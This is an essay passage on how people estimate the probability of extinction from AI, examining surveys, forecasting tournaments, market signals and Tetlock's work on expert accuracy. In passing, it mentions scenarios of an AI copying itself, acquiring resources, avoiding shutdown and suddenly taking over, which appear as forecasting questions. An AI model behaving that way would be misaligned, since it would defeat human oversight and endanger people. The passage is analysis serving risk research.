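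Serious flaws are probably more common than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. A safety argument can also fail because its theory is inadequate or its model leaves out something important. A separate argument without the same weaknesses can reduce the remaining doubt, but no argument can remove it.

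Physicists encountered the problem when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human calculation. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls finding major flaws in earlier assessments of "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that might start a runaway reaction. He objected that an upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth was hardly reassuring, since it allowed for an expected loss of about 100,000 lives.

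The correction works in the other direction for very high estimates. If an argument gives extinction a probability of 99.99%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 50% risk of extinction if it is, the chance of survival rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%. For estimates near 10%, Ord and colleagues say that the correction makes little difference, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That is true if flaws are rare, as they may be in physics, but it would be hard to claim that a six-step model of AI catastrophe has only a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If there is an even chance that Carlsmith's model is wrong, his 5% becomes 3% if the risk in that case is 1%, and about 28% if it is 50%. His model gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 50%, because both are estimates of the risk if the model is wrong.

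## Estimates drawn from surveys, tournaments and markets

Carlsmith's 5% and the blogger's 17.42% were each one person's judgment. Asking many people might give a better answer, because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but only if they are independent. The result also depends on who replies and how the organisers word the question.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early survey that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people who had attended one of two conferences, belonged to a Greek AI association or were among the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most jobs as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The 170 people who replied gave an average of 18% to the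 worst outcome, an existential catastrophe. The most cited authors gave it 8%.

The best-known surveys since then come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, as she explains in the group's *FAQ*. The group writes to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views on risk. It asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks how likely they think a very bad outcome is.

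| Survey taken in | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median for the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The worst outcome in the 2016 question was an "extremely bad" long-run effect of such machines, with human extinction as the example. The later figures come from a different question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question has no deadline, and it includes futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control.

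AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The mean answer to the main question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%. The political commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. This fits Portfolio's figures for all three versions of the question combined, in which 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

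### Answers that depend on the wording

In the 2023 round, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, and 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Each researcher answered only one version, so the individual answers weren't necessarily inconsistent, but the two medians can hardly both be right. The extra detail seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

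Forecasts of dates vary even more. In the same round, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance of machines being able to do all occupations until 2116. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so it is hard to explain the 56-year gap by anything except the wording. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

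Even the format of the answer can affect people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% under one version of the question and one in 15 million under another. The versions differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds, and in the examples they saw. Few people have a probability of extinction in mind before they are asked, so the scale they are given may influence their answer.

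Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the broader complaint that the AI Impacts survey, by asking about extinction, promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was among those who agreed, and he declined to take part. Grace thinks people underestimate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings, which arose partly because her group described the 2022 round too briefly. The objection to the topic is weaker than the evidence about wording, since nobody can learn what researchers think about extinction without mentioning it.

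### What a median of 10% means

The median is the middle answer in a survey, though news reports often treat it as the field's estimate. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can also change sharply when only a few of them change their answers. If 51 of 100 researchers say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it rises to 10% if two researchers switch from 5% to 10%.

Something similar probably happened between the last two rounds, when the median for the main question rose from 5% to 10% but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers became somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. The mean has the opposite weakness, since a few very high answers can pull it up. If the most worried tenth raised their answers from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise by three percentage points and the median would not change.

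Hanania thinks people can generally trust an expert consensus, but says these researchers "can't agree on anything". The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) and argues that predictions vary widely because "we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth, and she would have no reason to prefer one group's estimates if she had no clue at all.

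Despite the spread in their answers, the researchers agree to some extent. If the lower quartile is 1%, about three-quarters of them give extinction or disempowerment at least a 1% chance. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The survey is good evidence that most of the researchers who answered don't dismiss the danger. It is much weaker evidence that the danger is real, because even a perfect survey would only collect their conclusions without testing their reasons.

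### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 didn't reply. Of the 1,489 who answered one of the extinction questions, about 760 gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share for the whole mailing list could be anywhere from 4%, if nobody else on it would have given such an answer, to 96%, if everybody else would have. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't rule them out without knowing something about the people who didn't answer.

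AI Impacts looked for such differences after its first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares 406 respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied and finds only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. The invitation hadn't mentioned the subject, so people couldn't decide whether to open the survey based on their views on AI risk. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a separate 2019 survey with a 20% response rate, also reports little sign of serious bias. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. These checks are reassuring about the traits they measure, but they can't show whether people who worry about extinction were more willing to finish the survey, or whether others shared Dietterich's irritation and gave up.

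The mailing list also probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. That may matter, because when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI capabilities than those at frontier companies.

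The company researchers may know more, since they see new systems first. But people who think superintelligence is a fantasy are less likely to join a company that is trying to build it, which raises the group's estimates. People who think it will almost certainly kill everyone may refuse to join or may leave, which lowers them. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Those researchers could have either a low or a high p(doom), depending on whether they expect people to stay in control.

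Selection effects can be large in samples of people already interested in AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard talk on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment before the talk, about three times the mean for AI researchers in 2023. A slightly different question and advances in AI since then may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the existential-risk field gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

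Video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026 have the same weakness. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached current and former employees of AI companies through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are over-represented. The fact that twelve insiders are worried is a reason to listen to their arguments, but we can't tell from the interviews what share of their colleagues agree.

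### The tournament of 2022

Surveys seldom give people a reason to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to provide one with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, who had a record of assigning accurate probabilities, at least on questions that resolve within a year or two.

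The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

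The tournament's organisers hoped that the AI experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into a shared estimate. But the two groups still disagreed after months of discussion with money at stake, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' median was 3%.

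A low estimate could mean only that a person doesn't expect advanced AI this century. To allow for this, the tournament also asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their median probability of extinction then more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%. So doubts about the technology explain part of their low figure, but they also thought that humanity would very probably survive it. Even this higher estimate was well below Carlsmith's estimate for the later steps of his chain, once powerful systems are possible and affordable.

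Selection may have affected the tournament too. More of the experts than of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%, and participants who were unsure may well have settled near that number. Superforecasters, meanwhile, built their records on questions where expecting nothing dramatic to happen is usually right. Nobody knows whether that habit, which works very well for predicting elections, also works for predicting the arrival of superintelligence.

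*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a later paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record so far gives no strong reason to prefer either group's estimate.

### Rewards for predicting one another

The tournament could not pay prizes in 2100 for good forecasts of extinction, so it used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and of the experts. Participants scored better the closer these predictions came to the actual medians.

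Suppose a participant privately gives extinction a 20% chance but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.5%. She will score best by predicting 0.5%, so researchers should ask for her own credence separately. The method can still encourage careful thought. If she expects the superforecasters to weigh the evidence well, she can best predict their median by weighing it well herself. In 2021, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues tried the method on questions with known answers, and it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

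On those questions, though, the forecasters could draw on feedback from similar past questions. For extinction, a score that rewards agreement can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares. Everyone could answer 5% because they expect the others to, and they would all score perfectly even if the real danger were 50% or one in a million. Keynes described the same problem in the stock market, which he compared to a newspaper contest where readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

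Predictions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and the public for repeated forecasts over three years. One question asked what share of the panel would later say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described AI in 2030. The Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios, then corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. Someone who is certain that progress will fall on the border between moderate and rapid might expect 40% of the panel to choose "rapid" without thinking there is a 40% chance of rapid progress.

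### Why the sceptics and the worried still disagreed

The Institute then ran a smaller study on a narrower subject, with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group were experts in the field, and the "sceptical" group were mainly superforecasters. Lohn reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives 20% and 0.12%, apparently because each group moved slightly towards the other during the project. The concerned group's probability is still more than 160 times the sceptical group's.

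The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on questions that would resolve by 2030, such as whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer to a good crux must matter to at least one side, and the two sides must expect different answers.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a concerned person at 20% gives such a finding a 30% chance, and would go up to 27% if it happened and down to 17% if it didn't. Her average credence after the answer is

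0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 17% = 20%

so she doesn't expect to move in either direction. This is true of anyone who updates consistently, because a person who expected new evidence to lower her credence should already have lowered it. Now suppose a sceptic near 0.1% gives the finding only a 10% chance and would hardly react to it. If we take the midpoint of their forecasts, 20%, the concerned person's average credence becomes 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 17% = 19%, and the gap shrinks by about one point.

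The Institute calculated that one of the best real questions would have about the same effect, narrowing a gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point, or 5%. The two groups expected fairly similar things from the next few years, or would not have changed their views much if surprised. They disagreed mostly about the longer term, including how quickly very capable systems could overcome practical obstacles and whether people would react in time.

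The two groups were much closer when the Institute asked about a broader range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Many sceptics therefore thought AI could go badly wrong eventually but considered an existential catastrophe by 2100 far too fast or too extreme. People who saw only the 0.12% and 20% figures would miss this agreement. The original dispute is still substantive, because policies for the next 20 years depend on what is likely to happen this century.

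### Newer panels and forecasts by machines

LEAP has asked about catastrophe in a more detailed way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, nearly four times as long as AI Impacts asked of researchers in 2016. For the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave the following probabilities:

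| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical work. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would arrive at 4% by 2100, while someone certain of rapid progress would arrive at 10%. Two experts could therefore disagree about the total while agreeing on how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

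The same panel thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16%.

Another group of experts was far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered over several rounds and could revise their views after seeing those of the group. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths *or* $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than the death of a tenth of humanity. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at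 least one such outcome would be about 85% or more. The risks surely overlap, since a cyberattack might count under several headings, but even complete overlap would leave a chance of more than 10%. The gap between 16% and 85% is wide enough that the way a questionnaire divides up its subject could greatly affect the answer.

Arvind Narayanan advises LEAP, although he rejects using probabilities of AI extinction to guide policy. In the introduction to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Kapoor write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that they object specifically to doing so for existential risk from AI. These positions are consistent because forecasts about 50 deaths, unlike forecasts about extinction, will be tested against events often enough for people to learn which forecasters to trust.

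The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) uses AI systems as forecasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that it grades disasters by size, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of 10% of the world's population. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, is involved. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI causes a disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a disaster of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

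The smaller grades make AIRO easier to check than p(doom) alone. If events that kill a thousand people happen much more often than the forecasters expect, that will be a reason to doubt their forecasts for the larger grades too. But a tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as many people as a thousand. Accurate forecasts of small AI disasters would support the forecasts of large ones only if both come about in the same way, which is disputed. As with the line through terrorist attacks, extrapolating from small events to large ones could give an estimate that is wrong by a very large factor.

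Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Forecasts about AI catastrophe rely heavily on such conditions.

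*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, the same as for AI researchers in December 2024. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. But language models learn from text that people have written, including reports of these surveys, so their agreement probably reflects that text and adds little evidence for the 10% figure.

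### What interest rates would show

Some economists have looked for the odds of transformative AI in market prices, because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the best-known argument of this kind in January 2023, using real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation).

The argument begins with a person who can either spend money now or lend it and spend more later. If people expect to be much richer in future, an extra dollar then is worth less to them, so they will lend only at a high rate. If they may be dead, they will also want more in return for waiting. A formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's work on saving, with a term added for the risk of extinction, says roughly that

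*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the yearly growth of their spending, *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they grow richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and a *γ* of 1, the rate is 3%. If people were certain that AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

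Expecting either a wonderful future or a fatal one should therefore raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that investors expected neither kind of transformation within that time, so either transformative AI was far away or the market was badly wrong.

The strength of this argument depends on the forecast being tested. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to a *δ* of about 1% a year, which would raise the ten-year rate in the example from 3% to about 4%. A 10% chance of 30% growth throughout those ten years, with no risk of extinction, would raise it by almost exactly the same amount, because an extra dollar would be worth very little to people that rich. Even if we saw such a rise and knew that AI had caused it, we couldn't tell whether investors hoped for rapid growth or feared extinction.

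We would also struggle to tell whether AI had caused a one-point change in real interest rates, because other causes can produce larger changes. During 2022 the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than two percentage points, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't share the most confident predictions of imminent doom or abundance, but they give little evidence about whether investors' p(doom) is 10% or 1%.

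One way to reduce the noise is to look at the days around important AI news. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi did this in 2025 for major model releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes, including both extinction and extraordinary wealth, had become less likely. The result fits poorly with the view that each new model convinced investors that transformation was near. But a release can disappoint investors who had expected something better, so a fall in yields doesn't show that they thought the eventual risk was small.

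### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict doom whether they are short the market. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If AI is going to destroy the economy and kill everyone, share prices should fall at some point, and people who saw it coming could make money.

The challenge to short the market makes sense only if prices would fall well before extinction, as other investors become frightened, because nobody can spend the winnings afterward. A short seller could then take the profit and enjoy it, or spend it on trying to prevent the disaster. But someone who expects a sudden takeover would not expect to have time to do either.

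Even if there is a warning, a short seller can lose money by betting too early. Someone who shorts $100 of shares loses $100 if the price doubles, and the broker may demand that money long before the price collapses. Shares in AI companies might well double first, since a system close to being able to take over the world would presumably be very useful to its owners. A pessimist who expects an AI boom followed by catastrophe would do better to buy shares now and sell them before the catastrophe, if he could predict when it would come.

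Share prices also average over good outcomes, so a high price is compatible with a substantial fear of extinction if investors are hopeful enough about growth. Suppose investors value a company's shares at its yearly profit divided by the difference between the return they require and the growth they expect. If that difference is 4%, the shares are worth 25 times the profit. An extra 1% yearly risk of extinction raises the difference to 5% and cuts the price by a fifth, to 20 times the profit. But if the same investors also expect AI to raise yearly profit growth by one percentage point, the difference returns to 4% and the price stays at 25 times the profit.

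A more natural trade for the pessimist is to take out a long fixed-rate loan and spend the money now. This resembles the earlier bet in which the optimist pays first, and it doesn't require guessing when share prices will fall. But lenders want regular repayments and security such as a house, so most people can't borrow enough to move interest rates, however sure they are that the world will end. Market prices mainly reflect the views of people with a lot to invest, who may have thought no harder about superintelligence than anybody else.

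For the same reason, a worried person's ordinary finances are weak evidence of what they believe. The Irish Times asked whether it still makes sense to pay into a pension if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030. Paying in still makes sense because there is a 90% chance of needing the money.

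## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human extinction by AI, but forecasters have answered thousands of other questions about politics and technology whose outcomes we now know. A person's p(doom) deserves more trust if they were right about most of those questions.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He and the journalist Dan Gardner look back on the study in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Don’t trust expert predictions* (2005) gives the number as 82,361, probably because each prediction consisted of three ratings.

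In Tetlock's study, as Collins describes it in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, an expert might divide ten points among three outcomes for a country's economic growth: below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The average expert did slightly better than assigning each outcome equal odds, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting that the recent past would continue. More sophisticated statistical models did best. Experts forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than experts from other fields, though both did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

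The experts were also overconfident. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock recalls that analysts who were 80 or 90% confident were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. If we mechanically applied that correction to AI, someone 90% sure of doom would drop to 70%, and someone 90% sure of survival would raise their p(doom) from 10% to 30%. The correction may not fit questions about extinction, but it gives both of them a reason to be less sure.

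The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) that the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the "chimp", which guessed at random. The options left out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, so the chimp could never pick one. This is a fair objection to comparing experts with the chimp, but, as Collins points out, it doesn't help the experts in the comparison with a rule that simply continued the trend.

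### Fame and big ideas

Experts' predictions seem to have been less reliable the better known and more often quoted the experts were, according to Louis Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, as quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. Television producers may prefer guests who sound certain, and those experts were less accurate in Tetlock's data. If so, the pattern doesn't show that fame spoils people's judgment.

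The biggest difference between good and bad forecasters was how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for the two types. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes draw on many ideas and are quick to qualify their claims. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the trend rule, whereas hedgehogs lost to both. When an outcome contradicted their forecast, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

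Both optimists and pessimists about AI can be hedgehogs, relying on one big idea such as "new technology always turns out fine" or "smarter beings always take over." But a theory may be correct even if most people who rely on a single theory forecast badly. Tetlock's finding is therefore a reason to check how someone arrived at a p(doom) of 99% or 0.01%, but it can't replace examining their argument.

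Because the hedgehogs' mistakes partly cancelled out, their average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. This is encouraging for surveys of dogmatic people, as long as their views differ.

Tetlock also tested whether it helps to break a question into scenarios, as many models of AI risk do. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them for the probability of each of many detailed paths to a breakup or to continued unity, involving elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their average total was 1.58, and 2.09 for the foxes, who could imagine more ways for each path to come true. When the foxes scaled their numbers back to a total of 1, they ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs. This result supports the earlier warning about estimates that list many routes to an AI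 catastrophe.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Superintelligence may be decades away, and Tetlock's main study covered forecasts of at most five years. Readers have drawn stronger conclusions from it than he does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that Tetlock's 2005 book had shown that accurate long-term political forecasting is "to a good approximation, impossible". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reply in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book contained no evidence about forecasts beyond five years and never showed experts to be as bad as random guessing.

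Tetlock's surveys from 1988 and 1997 provided a test of longer-range forecasts. In both years he asked people how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes in national borders. By 2022 all the 25-year deadlines had passed. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes, and accuracy declined faster with time for border changes.

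The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and vanished if a nuclear war had broken out. So even a 25-year record can depend on one event that nearly happened, or that nobody took seriously.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that the forecasters had little time to think. The researchers also chose subjects on which some long-range skill was likely, where between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. Their result is good evidence against the claim that all long-range forecasting is hopeless. But forecasters could study the countries that had already built a nuclear bomb to learn which others were likely to, and there are no earlier superintelligences to learn from.

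### Dates for human-level AI

Early predictions about AI have an unimpressive record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everybody else's. A forecast that is always about 20 years away is of little use, but it is convenient for forecasters because it can excite people without soon being proved wrong.

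The median date in the latest AI Impacts survey, 2042, also falls within that window, about 17 years after researchers answered. In 2016, however, the median was 45 years away. Researchers have brought the date much closer as AI has improved. We'd expect this whether they were responding to evidence or to excitement, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, gives a reason to expect AI experts to predict better than the political experts Tetlock studied. It argues that research in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has progressed quite regularly over long periods, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. AI had shown similar trends in games and image recognition.

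But forecasters can misjudge even regular trends. Starting in 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI systems would do on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the results, which landed in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the combined forecast on Metaculus did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had adjusted, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

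### The 2022 tournament after three years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters and experts disagreed so widely about extinction, gives a broader test. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given in 2022 to what AI systems went on to achieve:

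| Test of AI systems | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results clearly aren't independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The evidence may therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by closer to a single factor of two to four. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios and get about 65 to one.

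Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 respectively.

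The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat members of the educated public. As in Tetlock's study, though, individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

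These rules lead to different expectations about superintelligence. Extending the trend suggests that AI will keep improving, perhaps until it far exceeds people, while the no-change rule suggests that humanity will continue to exist. Each rule did well on questions about the next few years. The dispute over p(doom) is largely about what happens if AI's improvement threatens humanity's survival.

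The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, hoping to learn whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations were all close to zero.

The superforecasters' errors about AI are still some reason to raise their p(doom). If they underestimated how fast AI would improve, they may also have underestimated the chance of it becoming dangerous this century. But their p(doom) rose only about fourfold when the organisers told them to assume very advanced AI by 2070, so correcting their timing wouldn't bring their estimate close to Hubinger's or Irving's.

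More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has affirmed it, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (0.99 against 0.91) if he hasn't.

AI has exceeded forecasts on some benchmarks, but other forecasts have overestimated its progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described a rapid path to superintelligence in enough detail that the group could check it against events. When the group did so in 2026, it found that progress had been slower than in the scenario.

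### Pinker's predictions of limits

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who thinks people exaggerate the danger from AI, to a public debate. Pinker refused and explained his views in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家, he argued that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, but thinks careful engineering and independent oversight are the way to deal with them. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly companies would release them.

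Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's earlier doubts, beginning in 2019, around the time of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. In 2022 both joined an argument about whether such models would keep improving as companies made them larger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had found that GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right, and GPT-4 did. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalled that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the latest models couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

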